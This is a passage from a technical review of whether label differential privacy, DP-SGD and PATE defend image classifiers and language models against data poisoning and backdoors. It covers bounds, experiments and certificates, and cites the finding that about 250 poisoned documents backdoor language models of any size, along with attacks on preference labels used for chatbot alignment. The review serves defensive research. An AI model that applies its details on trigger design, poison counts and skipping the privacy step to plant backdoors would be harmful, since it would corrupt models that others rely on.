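| 100 | 2.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 12% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD. If the cost never exceeds 1, Ma and colleagues show that

J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + s) − s, where s = δ/(e^ε − 1).

The right-hand side eventually falls to zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a starting cost of 0.99, this happens at 93 records. Randomised response has δ = 0, so the stronger version of the bound still applies, but at 93 records it guarantees a cost of only about 0.0001.

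An attack may fail even when the bound is high. Razmi and colleagues call the bound loose, and when Ma and colleagues attacked two simple private learners, they did less damage than the theory allows. They suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the bound implies, although a stronger attack could come closer to the bound.

### How many records an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* covers 72 language models trained from scratch, with a trigger that made them produce gibberish. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 malicious documents worked on both. Further tests used a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and a later stage of training on example prompts and answers. In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples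 and hardly at all on their share of the data.

A defender therefore cannot rely on clean data to dilute the poison. For the bound to guarantee no worse than a halving against 250 poisoned records, ε must be at most 0.0028. At that budget, randomised response with ten classes leaves 10.02% of labels unchanged, compared with 10% if labels were picked at random. More data would in principle compensate for the noise, but by the convex-problem bound of Ghazi and colleagues, matching the error at ε = 1 would take about 130,000 times as many examples.

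Web documents have no class labels to randomise, so these experiments do not test label DP. However, they show that a few hundred planted records is a realistic number. With that many, the formal guarantee gives no meaningful bound for any ε that leaves a useful model.

### Which two datasets label DP compares

The bound limits the damage relative to J(D), so its usefulness depends on the choice of D. Under ordinary DP, D can be a dataset without the attacker's images, but under label DP those images stay in D and only their labels can differ.

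For a dirty-label attack, the useful comparison is with a dataset in which the same patched trucks are correctly labelled "truck". Nothing in that dataset links the patch to deer, so a model trained on it should have a low ASR, and the bound limits how much the false labels can raise it. If an attacker changes labels without adding a trigger to any training image, as in the FLIP attack of Jha and colleagues, D is the original dataset and the label DP bound applies to the entire attack.

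In a clean-label attack, the patched deer images already carry the label "deer", so the poisoned dataset and its correctly labelled version are identical. Comparing them bounds the ASR only by itself, however small ε is. A defender could instead compare the dataset with one in which the patched deer have wrong labels, and the bound would formally apply with k equal to the number of patched images. But Turner and colleagues made clean-label attacks work by altering the images, which label DP treats as fixed.

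A guarantee against altered images needs noise on the images. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add random noise to every training image, remove it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), and train on the result. For the formal guarantee, they repeat this many times and take a majority vote among the models. They trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. Across seven clean-label attacks, the defence cut the success rate to between 0% and 16%. The evidence on triggers is weaker. In the tests that adapted a pre-trained network, the two backdoor attacks succeeded at most 1% and 7% of the time even without added noise, which left little for the defence to prevent.

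### Why the target label stays in front

For a dirty-label attack with hundreds of planted images, any protection must come from how the model learns, since the formal bound no longer helps. Randomised response has a property that works against the defender here. If a share t of the patched images carries a given label beforehand, its expected share afterwards is

(t · (e^ε − 1) + 1) / (e^ε + K − 1).

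This rises with t for every ε above zero, so the noise brings the labels' frequencies closer together without changing their order. Suppose an attacker plants 500 patched trucks labelled "deer" in a ten-class dataset. With ε = 1, about 116 keep that label and about 43 receive each of the other nine, including "truck". Given unlimited data, a model that learned the most common label for patched images would predict "deer" every time, at any ε above zero. Symmetric noise can therefore stop a backdoor only if there are too few planted examples or the model is too slow to learn the trigger.

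The last column below quantifies the first condition as the approximate number of planted images needed for "deer" to lead any one other label by three standard deviations, a gap that chance would rarely erase.

| ε | "deer" labels left out of 500 | Each other label | Planted images for a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 49 | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 47 | 590 |
| 1 | 116 | 43 | 120 |
| 2 | 225 | 31 | 21 |

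The same calculation applies to honest classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, far short of 17,000, which is consistent with the finding that LP-2ST and ALIBI fell to chance accuracy at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, 100 images would probably be too few for an attacker, but 1,000 would probably be enough.

When labels have two values, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, randomised response in theory reduces the effective number of examples from n to ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² · n, according to *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. At ε = 1 this leaves 21%, so 250 planted comparisons carry about as much information as 53 without noise. An attacker can make up the difference by planting 4.7 times as many. The noise also reduces the information in honest data by the same factor.

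It is less certain that label noise would slow the learning of a backdoor. In the language-model experiments, packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each of them less effective. The researchers hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. Label noise would interfere with those updates, because at ε = 1 about three patched images train the model towards another class for every one that trains it towards "deer". But Razmi and colleagues suspect, from a pattern in their DP-SGD tests, that a heavily perturbed model can fail to learn ordinary images and still learn a repetitive trigger. If label noise works the same way, it would harm performance on ordinary images before it weakened the backdoor.

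### Two outcomes of two-stage training

The fixed order of labels does not apply to multi-stage training, because the noise there depends on the image. The second stage can remove planted labels or reinforce them, and a worked example shows the size of the difference.

With ε = 1 and the same 500 patched trucks split evenly between the two parts of the data, plain randomised response on the first part leaves about 58 of its 250 patched trucks labelled "deer" and 21 labelled "truck". The labels given to the other 250 depend on what the first-stage model learned from the first part's noisy labels.

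If the model has not learned the trigger, it classifies each image as it would an ordinary truck. It might give "truck" a probability of 80% and "automobile" 10%. That 8-to-1 ratio exceeds the threshold of 2.7 to 1, so RRWithPrior ignores the given label and outputs "truck" for all 250 images. If the model were less confident, with "truck" at 50% and "automobile" at 30%, RRWithPrior would choose at random between those two labels and still never output "deer".

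If the first-stage model learned the trigger, it might give "deer" 80% and "truck" 10%. RRWithPrior then outputs "deer" for all 250, preserving more of the planted labels than plain randomised response would. If the model only partly learned the trigger and gives "deer" 40% and "truck" 50%, RRWithPrior can output either class and preserves 73% of the planted labels.

| First-stage model's view of a patched truck | Final "deer" labels | Final "truck" labels |
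|---|---|---|
| Plain randomised response, no second stage | 116 | 43 |
| Missed the trigger, sure of "truck" | 58 | 271 |
| Missed the trigger, torn between "truck" and "automobile" | 58 | 146 |
| Half-learned the trigger | 241 | 89 |
| Learned the trigger | 308 | 21 |

The final model trains on both parts. If the first stage did not learn the trigger, most of the labels the final model sees for patched trucks are correct or at least harmless. If the first stage did learn it, 62% of the patched images are labelled "deer", compared with 23% under plain randomised response.

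Splitting the data helps the defender somewhat, because the first-stage model sees only half the poisoned images. If an attacker patched 100 images, about 50 would be in the first part, of which 12 would keep the label "deer" and four would get each of the other labels. Random variation could easily hide a lead that small. With 250 patched images in the first part, the lead is clear enough for the model to learn.

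ALIBI has a similar feedback loop, but it never freezes its corrected labels after one stage. Both methods satisfy ε-label DP regardless of how training turns out. At ε = 1, the bound for 500 labels permits almost any ASR, so a defender cannot use the formal guarantee to predict whether the second stage will remove the backdoor or strengthen it.

### Certificates for individual predictions

Label noise can give a much stronger guarantee if the defender averages over it. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an imaginary vote. With two classes, flip every training label independently with probability q, train a classifier, and record its prediction for one test image. Repeat this for every possible pattern of flips, and let p be the winning class's share of the vote. An attacker who changes r of the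 original labels changes the probabilities of the different patterns, but only by a limited amount:

1. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), is r(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q).
2. The winner of the vote cannot change while this divergence is at most −½ · ln(4p(1 − p)).

The prediction is therefore safe against r changed labels as long as

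r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q)).

If the winner has 99% of the vote, the formula certifies 19 changed labels at q = 0.4 and none at q = 0.1. More noise gives more protection for the same vote, but it also pushes the vote towards an even split. A slower, exact calculation certifies about twice as many changes as the formula.

Flipping labels with probability q is the same as two-class randomised response with ε = ln((1 − q)/q), so q = 0.4 corresponds to an ε of about 0.41. Group privacy alone would certify nine label changes for the same 99% vote. The formula does better because it uses the exact form of the noise, whereas the group privacy bound must hold for any noise that satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

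Nobody can train a neural network on every pattern of label flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead used a linear classifier on fixed image features, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This let them bound the vote mathematically, without sampling, with roughly as much computation as ordinary classification. The features must be learned from other data or without labels, because poisoned labels could otherwise corrupt them.

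On CIFAR-10, with features learned without labels and q = 0.12, the smoothed classifier correctly classified half of the test images and certified those predictions against 175 changed labels. Certified accuracy stayed above chance up to 427 changes, just under 1% of the training set. The contrast with an undefended model was sharpest on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Changing at most 23 labels was enough to alter more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions, whereas the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test images against the same number of changes. The method reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat. It scored 94.5% at telling handwritten 1s from 7s, while the undefended network scored 99.1%.

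The Dogfish result used very little noise (q = 0.0001), which corresponds to an ε of about 9.2 and gives almost no privacy. The certificate works because the vote is almost unanimous. By the formula, certifying 23 changes at this noise level requires the losing class to have less than about 10^(−184) of the vote.

This also explains why the bound of Ma and colleagues looks so weak for neural networks. The bound multiplies the ASR without the false labels by e^(kε), so it is useful only if that ASR is small enough. With ε = 1 and k = 250 planted labels, it guarantees an ASR below 50% only if the ASR without those labels is under about 10^(−109). Such a small probability can be calculated for a linear classifier, but no test could confirm it for a neural network.

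A certificate guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if some training labels were different, which is useful only if the prediction is right. If planted labels have already made "deer" the majority vote for a truck image with the trigger patch, the method may certify "deer". Rosenfeld and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ordinary test images, not triggered ones. They suggest adding noise to training images as well as labels to defend against backdoors, but their experiments cover only labels. Their test is harsher than a backdoor in one respect, because it lets the attacker choose a different set of labels to change for each test image, while a backdoor has to work on all triggered images with a single set.

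### Attackers who act after the randomiser

Everything so far assumes that the defender randomises the labels after the attacker has planted them. In local differential privacy, each person's device instead randomises the label before sending it, so that the company never sees the true one. A dishonest contributor can skip that step and send any label they choose.

Randomising labels loses most of its protection if attackers control the devices that do it. If the defender randomises 500 planted "deer" labels at ε = 1, about 116 remain "deer". Attackers who control the devices can send all 500 unchanged, or match the defender's 116 by sending only that many. The group-privacy bound no longer applies either, because it limits the influence of randomised labels only.

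Methods that correct for the noise increase an attacker's influence. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain this with a survey in which every answer is +1 or −1. Each device keeps the true answer with probability (1 + ε)/2, which uses a privacy budget of about 2ε. On average, a report equals ε times the true answer, so the company divides the mean report by ε to estimate the true mean. This division also magnifies any false report. An attacker who switches m of n reports from −1 to +1 moves the estimate by 2m/(εn), while switching the same number of answers before the noise is added would move it by only 2m/n on average. With 10,000 people, 100 attackers and ε = 0.1, the two shifts are 0.2 and 0.02.

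Cheu and colleagues prove that no one-round local method can avoid this problem, and that it grows with the number of possible answers. When the method estimates how common each of d answers is, the attackers' influence grows by a factor of roughly √d/ε. Attackers who make up about ε/√d of the participants can then make the results meaningless. For 10,000 possible answers and ε = 1, that is around 1%.

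The same thing happens with human preferences between chatbot answers. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, compare the two orders when an attacker can change a share α of the labels. They analyse linear models and correct for randomised response by rescaling each label by

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2.2 at ε = 1, 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1. If the training data covers all directions of the feature space well enough, the error is at most proportional to:

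- α + c(ε)/√n when the attacker acts before the randomiser
- c(ε) · α + c(ε)/√n when the attacker acts after it.

More data shrinks the second term in each line, but the attacker's contribution remains. If the attacker acts after the randomiser, that contribution is multiplied by c(ε), so stronger privacy makes the attacker more powerful. Zhou and colleagues believe this factor is unavoidable when the data has good coverage, and suspect that √c(ε) may be achievable otherwise.

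They also tried both orders on GPT2-large, a small language model, using 1,697 synthetic comparisons of financial advice. A larger model judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the version before preference training. With 10% of the labels corrupted, the results were:

| ε | Win rate, corruption before noise | Win rate, corruption after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
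| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The differences match the theory in direction, but at ε = 1 the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. The corruption was also random and involved no trigger. Part of the effect arises because the two orders leave different numbers of wrong labels. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of the labels end up wrong when noise is applied after the corruption and 44% when it is applied before, because noise applied last sometimes flips a corrupted label back.

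Later theoretical work, including *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), keeps the distinction. *SquareχPO* (2025) adds the central case, in which a trusted party collects the raw labels and applies the privacy step itself, so corruption can only happen before that step. This arrangement is safer against planted labels, but contributors have to trust the company with their true answers. To reduce that conflict, Cheu and colleagues recommend using software to verify that each device ran the randomiser, and cryptographic methods to reproduce the central arrangement without letting anyone see the raw data.

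## Testing label privacy against a planted patch

Once an attacker plants hundreds of labels, the formal guarantees permit almost any ASR, so only experiments can show how much protection label DP gives in practice. Razmi and colleagues (preprint 2023, published 2024) ran the main direct test. They compared LP-2ST and ALIBI with two methods for full differential privacy, DP-SGD and PATE (in which many teacher models vote on the labels for a student). They conclude that label DP protects privacy less than full DP but can be the better defence against backdoors if the defender tunes it carefully.

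### The set-up

Razmi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each dataset they picked two classes at random, put a 4×4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of half the training images in one class, and relabelled those images as the other class. On CIFAR-10 this gave 2,500 planted images, or 5% of the training set. They patched half the class so that the model would reliably learn the backdoor but still have enough clean images to learn the class itself.

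For CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues used a ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a small classification head on top. For MNIST, they trained a much smaller network from scratch. They left out data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, because it weakens backdoor attacks by itself and would have biased the comparison. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) proposes augmentation with a privacy guarantee as a defence against backdoors.

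Without any defence, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an ASR of 98.1%. For the MNIST model, these figures were 98.92% and 100%. Results for label DP varied from run to run, so Razmi and colleagues trained each label-DP model ten times with different random noise and averaged the results.

### Results with half a class poisoned

At ε = 1, LP-2ST cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 39%, and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. The 39% is an average, so every run could have come out near 39%, or the backdoor could have failed in some runs and worked almost perfectly in others.

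The second possibility follows from LP-2ST's two-stage design. Razmi and colleagues put 40% of the CIFAR-10 images in the first stage, which would include about 1,000 of the 2,500 patched ones. In the truck example, about 232 of these would keep the label "deer" and about 85 would become "truck". The second stage would restore or remove most of the other planted labels, depending on whether the first-stage model had learned the patch.

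The results also depended on the temperature T, which has no effect on the privacy budget. LP-2ST can sharpen the first model's predictions by dividing its raw class scores by a T below 1. Sharpening raised accuracy, as Ghazi and colleagues had found, but it also lowered the ASR, which surprised Razmi and colleagues. Their explanation is that a patched image still looks partly like its original class, so the first model ranks the original class and the target class as the two most likely. Sharpening then makes the method choose the original class more often.

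The formula for randomised response with a prior supports this explanation. The method ignores the given label when the most probable class is more than e^ε times as likely as the next. Sharpening the probabilities with a temperature of T lowers that threshold to e^(εT), as measured on the unsharpened probabilities. Razmi and colleagues used T = 0.1 for CIFAR-10, so at ε = 1 the threshold dropped from 2.7 to 1.1. Suppose the first model gives a patched truck a 50% chance of being a truck and a 40% chance of being a deer. On such images, 73% of the planted "deer" labels would survive without sharpening, but none would survive with T = 0.1. If the two probabilities were reversed, sharpening would label every one of these images "deer". The lower ASR therefore suggests that the first model usually still ranked the original class above the target.

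Changing the share of images in the first stage had no clear effect on the ASR, although a larger first stage gave higher accuracy.

ALIBI did worse against this heavy attack. As the noise increased, its accuracy and ASR fell roughly in proportion, so any setting that kept the model useful also left the backdoor working. Razmi and colleagues attribute this to ALIBI changing all the labels just once, at the start, but LP-2ST also randomises each label only once, so this cannot explain the difference. A likelier cause is ALIBI's feedback loop, which strengthens the planted labels on every later pass once the model starts to learn the patch.

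The training curves are consistent with this. Without noise, the loss on patched images fell below the loss on clean images within the first few passes, so all the models learned the backdoor faster than the ordinary task. At ε = 1, the loss on patched images was higher instead, clearly so under LP-2ST, while the two curves stayed close together under ALIBI. DP-SGD resisted the patched images mainly in the early passes, so Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping its training early.

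DP-SGD gave its best result at ε = 0.5. The most effective defence overall was PATE with its privacy noise switched off, which has no privacy guarantee. The trends on MNIST were similar.

### Fewer planted images

Razmi and colleagues then fixed ε at 1 and varied the share of the class they poisoned. Clean accuracy barely changed, but the ASR rose with the number of planted images. When they poisoned 10% of the class or less (up to 500 images on CIFAR-10), the attack failed against DP-SGD, LP-2ST and ALIBI. Accuracy was about 10% lower than without a defence.

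This result is far better than the formal bound can guarantee. It is also better than we would expect from the label counts, because with 500 planted images the target label is still clearly the most common after plain randomised response. It therefore supports the idea that label noise makes a trigger harder to learn even then.

It is uncertain, though, how much the defences contributed to this result. The undefended ASR of 98.1% comes from the test with 2,500 planted images, and the paper's text gives no undefended ASR for 500. A head trained on fixed features might learn the patch less reliably from 500 images even without noise.

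In their final comparison, Razmi and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 10% and looked for the largest ε (the least noise) at which each method held the ASR to 1% or less.

| Method | Privacy covers | ε | Clean accuracy | Loss against 91.24% | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | Labels | 2 | 89.53% | 1.7 points | 59 s |
| DP-SGD | Images and labels | 2 | 88.67% | 2.6 points | 140 s |
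| PATE | No privacy at this setting | infinite | 85.02% | 6.2 points | 220 s |
| LP-2ST | Labels | 0.9 | 79.9% | 11.3 points | 58 s |

LP-2ST did better than ALIBI against 2,500 planted images, but ALIBI did better against 500. ALIBI's repeated corrections could explain both results. When few images carry the patch, the model may correct their planted labels, but when many do, it may learn the patch and restore those labels.

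### Does tuned label DP beat full DP?

The table only partly supports the conclusion of Razmi and colleagues. ALIBI beat DP-SGD by 0.86 percentage points, or 86 of the 10,000 test images, while LP-2ST was almost nine points behind DP-SGD. A defender who wants privacy could reasonably give up less than a point of accuracy for DP-SGD's stronger guarantee.

The difference in speed is larger. Both label-DP methods trained in less than half the time DP-SGD needed, because it has to process each example's effect on the weights separately. Saving 80 seconds hardly matters when training only a head, but Razmi and colleagues point out that time could become a bottleneck for DP-SGD and PATE when a defender trains a whole network.

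A more serious problem is that Razmi and colleagues used the ASR to tune every method. They looked for settings that combined high accuracy with a low ASR, and they chose ε for the final table by measuring the ASR directly. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot measure the ASR. Razmi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for one of DP-SGD's settings, but it applies to all four methods. A defender who copied ALIBI's ε of 2 would be relying on the attacker having planted no more than about 500 images.

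The experiment also used only one kind of trigger, a small patch in a fixed position. It included no clean-label attack and no attacker who adapted to the defence. For future work, Razmi and colleagues suggest testing attacks that change only labels.

The fixed ResNet-50 features also limit what can be concluded from the CIFAR-10 results. Poisoned images could influence only the head, whereas a network trained in full could develop features specific to the patch. The MNIST results offer some reassurance, since that network trained from scratch, but classifying handwritten digits is much easier than classifying photographs.

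Anyone repeating the work would also have to guess some of the settings. For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, the preprint lists the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) as RMSProp in one place and plain SGD in another, while the published version gives RMSProp. The choice matters because, in tests by Razmi and colleagues, the optimiser changed how quickly the ASR fell as noise increased. The published version omits the preprint's description of label DP as a "faster and more accurate alternative" to DP-SGD and PATE, but keeps the claim about careful tuning.

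### Noise, clipping or tuning

Researchers were already arguing about whether differential privacy itself stops poisoning. The argument centres on DP-SGD, which changes ordinary training in two ways. For each example it calculates a gradient g, the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example. It then applies two steps:

1. Clipping: shorten g to a maximum length C, by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
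2. Noise: add up the clipped gradients in the batch, add random noise with standard deviation σC, and divide by the number of examples.

Neither step gives differential privacy by itself. If clipping alone stops an attack, the protection therefore doesn't come from privacy.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, studied how poisoned examples affect gradients. They retrained a network on pictures of clothing after adding a white square to 1% of the images and labelling those images "coat". At first, the poisoned images produced much larger gradients than the clean ones, but the difference shrank as the network learned the patch, so clipping should have most effect early in training. Hong and colleagues used the patched images only to study gradients and did not measure an ASR for them, although Razmi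 and colleagues describe the work as unpromising for backdoors.

They tested the defence against other kinds of poisoning. In one test, an attacker used a single altered example with a correct label to make the model misclassify one chosen input. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping alone cut the success rate from 47% to 9%. When the attacker could use several examples, clipping raised the average number needed from about one to more than five, but the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Adding noise cut that success rate to 7% but reduced the model's accuracy by three-quarters.

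Hong and colleagues explain that clipping limits each gradient separately, so poisoned examples that push the weights in the same direction can still add up to a large change. Adding noise disturbs that shared direction. By this reasoning, clipping alone should do little against a backdoor, which usually relies on hundreds of similar examples.

Experiments on text contradict that prediction. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) planted the trigger phrase "differential privacy" in film reviews (IMDb), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and short questions (TREC), poisoning less than 0.5% of each dataset. To exclude ordinary mistakes from the ASR, they subtracted the share of the same test texts that the model assigns to the target class without the trigger.

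On DBPedia, with 500 poisoned entries among 560,000, clipping alone removed the backdoor from the language model BERT once C was small enough. Reducing C from 0.0001 to 0.00001 cut the ASR from 99.4% to zero, while accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 99.2%. With noise alone, doubling σ from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the ASR just as abruptly, from 99.2% to zero, and left accuracy at 99.1%. A defender therefore could not have used accuracy alone to tell which settings were safe.

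Combining the two steps helped when neither was strong enough alone. The next table shows accuracy followed by ASR for BERT.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.2%, 90.7% | 87.4%, 50.1% | 87.5%, 90.8% | 86.8%, 33.9% |
| DBPedia | 95.6%, 75.1% | 99.1%, 99.4% | 99.1%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 44.5% |
| TREC | 95.8%, 100% | 92.8%, 95.1% | 87.2%, 80.2% | 87.4%, 30.8% |

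TREC was the hardest case. Neither step alone removed the backdoor without ruining the classifier. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because the trigger makes up a larger part of a short question. On DBPedia, mild clipping or noise raised the ASR along with the accuracy, so a setting that helps the model learn its task can also help it learn the trigger. The noise levels that worked on IMDb and DBPedia were far too low to give meaningful privacy.

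Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, make the case against privacy as the cause. They trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. To make the classifier misread one chosen test image, they planted five copies of it with the wrong label. They then measured the loss on that image and calculated

vulnerability = (loss with defence and poison − loss with neither) / (loss with poison only − loss with neither).

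A perfect defence scores 0, and a defence that makes no difference scores 1. With a method that adds random noise to the training objective, the median score was 9.2 at ε = 2, 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5. By this measure, stronger privacy (smaller ε) made the classifier more vulnerable. Clipping without noise did better, with a median score of 0.24 at its best setting, but at that setting it beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases.

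This measure counts all damage to the chosen image, including damage from the privacy noise. A private model could be unaffected by the poison and still score badly because the noise had made it inaccurate. Oprea and Jagielski defend this choice by arguing that a wrong answer is equally harmful whatever caused it. With two classes, any wrong answer is also the one the attacker wants. In a ten-class backdoor attack, however, the attacker fails if a patched truck is misread as a frog instead of the target class, and the lost accuracy is measured separately. Their results are therefore good evidence that privacy noise reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence about its effect on a trigger, which their attack did not use.

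Razmi and colleagues varied DP-SGD's settings one at a time on their patched CIFAR-10 images. With clipping fixed, more noise lowered both accuracy and ASR, at a rate that depended on the optimiser. With noise fixed, the effect of clipping depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They argue that such differences explain why earlier studies disagreed. The experiments suggest that noise and clipping can each weaken a backdoor, but that ε is a poor predictor of how much they do so. The same applies to label DP, where changing LP-2ST's temperature altered the ASR while ε stayed at 1.

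### Softening labels without noise

Label smoothing is a common training technique that resembles label DP but involves no randomness. It takes a share α of each label's weight and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

smoothed label = (1 − α) × original label + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing turns a planted "deer" label into 91% "deer" and 1% each of the other classes. Randomised response over K classes produces labels of this form on average, with α = K/(e^ε + K − 1). Smoothing with α = 0.1 therefore matches the average effect of randomised response with an ε of about 4.5, while ε = 1 corresponds to α = 0.85.

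Smoothing should be a weaker defence than randomised response because it is not random. Randomised response can by chance change enough planted labels to erase a small backdoor, but smoothing leaves "deer" as the most likely class on every planted image. Smoothing should therefore make the model less confident about patched trucks without changing the class it predicts, and the ASR depends only on the predicted class.

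Smoothing gives no differential privacy either, because anyone can read the original label from the smoothed one. Struppek and Hintersdorf (2023) found in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* that ordinary smoothing makes model inversion more effective. In this attack, an attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct typical images of a class, such as a person's face. A negative α made the attacks less effective and outperformed the best existing defences. But a negative α gives the labelled class a weight above 1 and every other class a weight below 0, so it would reinforce a planted label and is unlikely to defend against backdoors.

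### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the label-DP results by late 2026. The closest later work is *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026). Rose and Oprea train 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST, each on a random sample of the data with noise added, and take a majority vote. They can then prove that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker altered a limited number of training examples by a limited amount.

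Some tests also added noise to the labels, keeping each one 90% of the time. That corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 with ten classes and 2.2 with two. The two-class tasks were the only ones where label noise improved on random sampling alone. The best result was in distinguishing 1s from 7s, where strong noise on both images and labels gave guarantees against changes to as much as 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, label noise did more harm than good. Rose and Oprea explain that a noisy image still contains plenty of information, whereas the label is the model's only indication of what to learn.

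This is evidence against label noise as a source of provable protection, but it doesn't contradict Razmi and colleagues, who measured how often one real attack succeeded. The attacker in the label-noise tests changed training images and labels but added no trigger to the test image. The changes to each image were also small. On MNIST the limit was a distance of 1, while adding a white 4×4 patch to a black background changes the image by a distance of 4 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

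Full DP has an advantage here because its guarantee covers the planted images as well as their labels. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DP-SGD with random noise on the test image. Its guarantee covers the poisoned training examples and the trigger, if the trigger is faint. In one set of MNIST tests, the limit on the trigger was a distance of 0.2. The method also requires training many models to estimate the vote.

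*Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tested an attacker who can skip the privacy step in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. The study used DP-SGD at ε = 1. Without any other defence, the ASR was close to 100% when the attacker skipped DP-SGD, but much lower when the attacker applied it like everyone else. Some attackers may still choose to apply it, because the noise that weakens their backdoor can also hide their updates from software that looks for suspicious ones.

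## Noisy votes of many teachers as training labels

The most effective defence in the tests by Razmi and colleagues was a version of PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) with no privacy guarantee. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced PATE to learn from sensitive data without publishing any model trained directly on it. Outsiders receive only a student model, which learns from public images that a group of teacher models has labelled by vote. PATE combines distillation with privacy noise, which contribute very unequally to stopping a backdoor.

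### From private records to a student

Razmi and colleagues used the improved version that Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) describe in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*:

1. Split the private data into parts that share no records, and train one teacher on each part.
2. Take an unlabelled public image, ask every teacher for its class, and count the votes.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest count. If the result is below a threshold T, drop the image.
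4. Otherwise, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every count, and give the image the label with the highest noisy count.
5. Train the student on the labelled images and keep the teachers private.

Only one teacher trains on each private record, so a record can change at most one vote per image. The noise hides a change of that size, so the method guarantees full differential privacy.

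The noise rarely changes the outcome when the teachers agree. With two classes, the chance that it overturns a vote is ½ · erfc(lead / 2σ₂), where erfc is a standard function for the tails of the normal distribution. If σ₂ is 40, a vote of 130 to 70 comes out wrong 14% of the time, and a vote of 180 to 20 comes out wrong 0.2% of the time. Close votes also use more of the privacy budget, because a single teacher could decide them. Dropping them saves privacy budget and removes the labels most likely to be wrong. The check in step 3 uses privacy budget even for images that fail it, so Papernot and colleagues make σ₁ several times larger than σ₂. They recommend setting T at 60% to 80% of the number of teachers.

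On handwritten digits, their student reached 98.5% accuracy with 286 labels and an ε of 1.97, against 99.2% without privacy. The 2016 version, which used Laplace noise and labelled every image, needed an ε of 8.03 to reach 98.1%. On a harder task, with 150 typographic symbols and at least 10% of the images mislabelled, the student reached 75.5% at ε = 2.03, against 82.2% without privacy. This took 5,000 teachers and 65 million private images, which is more data than most defenders have.

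### How many teachers a false label needs

Suppose 200 teachers vote on an image, 130 for "truck" and 70 for "deer". One poisoned record affects only one teacher and can at worst switch that teacher's vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 29 such records, "truck" still wins 101 to 99, and a thirtieth would produce a tie.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turn this argument into a guarantee. The vote tolerates this many added or removed records:

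(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller. The guarantee needs no noise, but it assumes that a record's contents alone decide which part it joins, so that adding one record does not move the others. Patching and relabelling an existing truck record then counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another, which may join a different part. The vote of 130 to 70 is therefore safe against 29 added records but only 14 altered ones.

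A threshold makes planting a false label even harder. Suppose that, without poisoning, 190 teachers would label a patched truck "truck" and five would label it "deer". Under a simple majority, the attacker must switch 93 teachers to make "deer" win. With a threshold of 180 and no noise, the attacker must switch 175. Switching fewer can at most get the image dropped from the student's training data.

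### Which parts of PATE stop the backdoor

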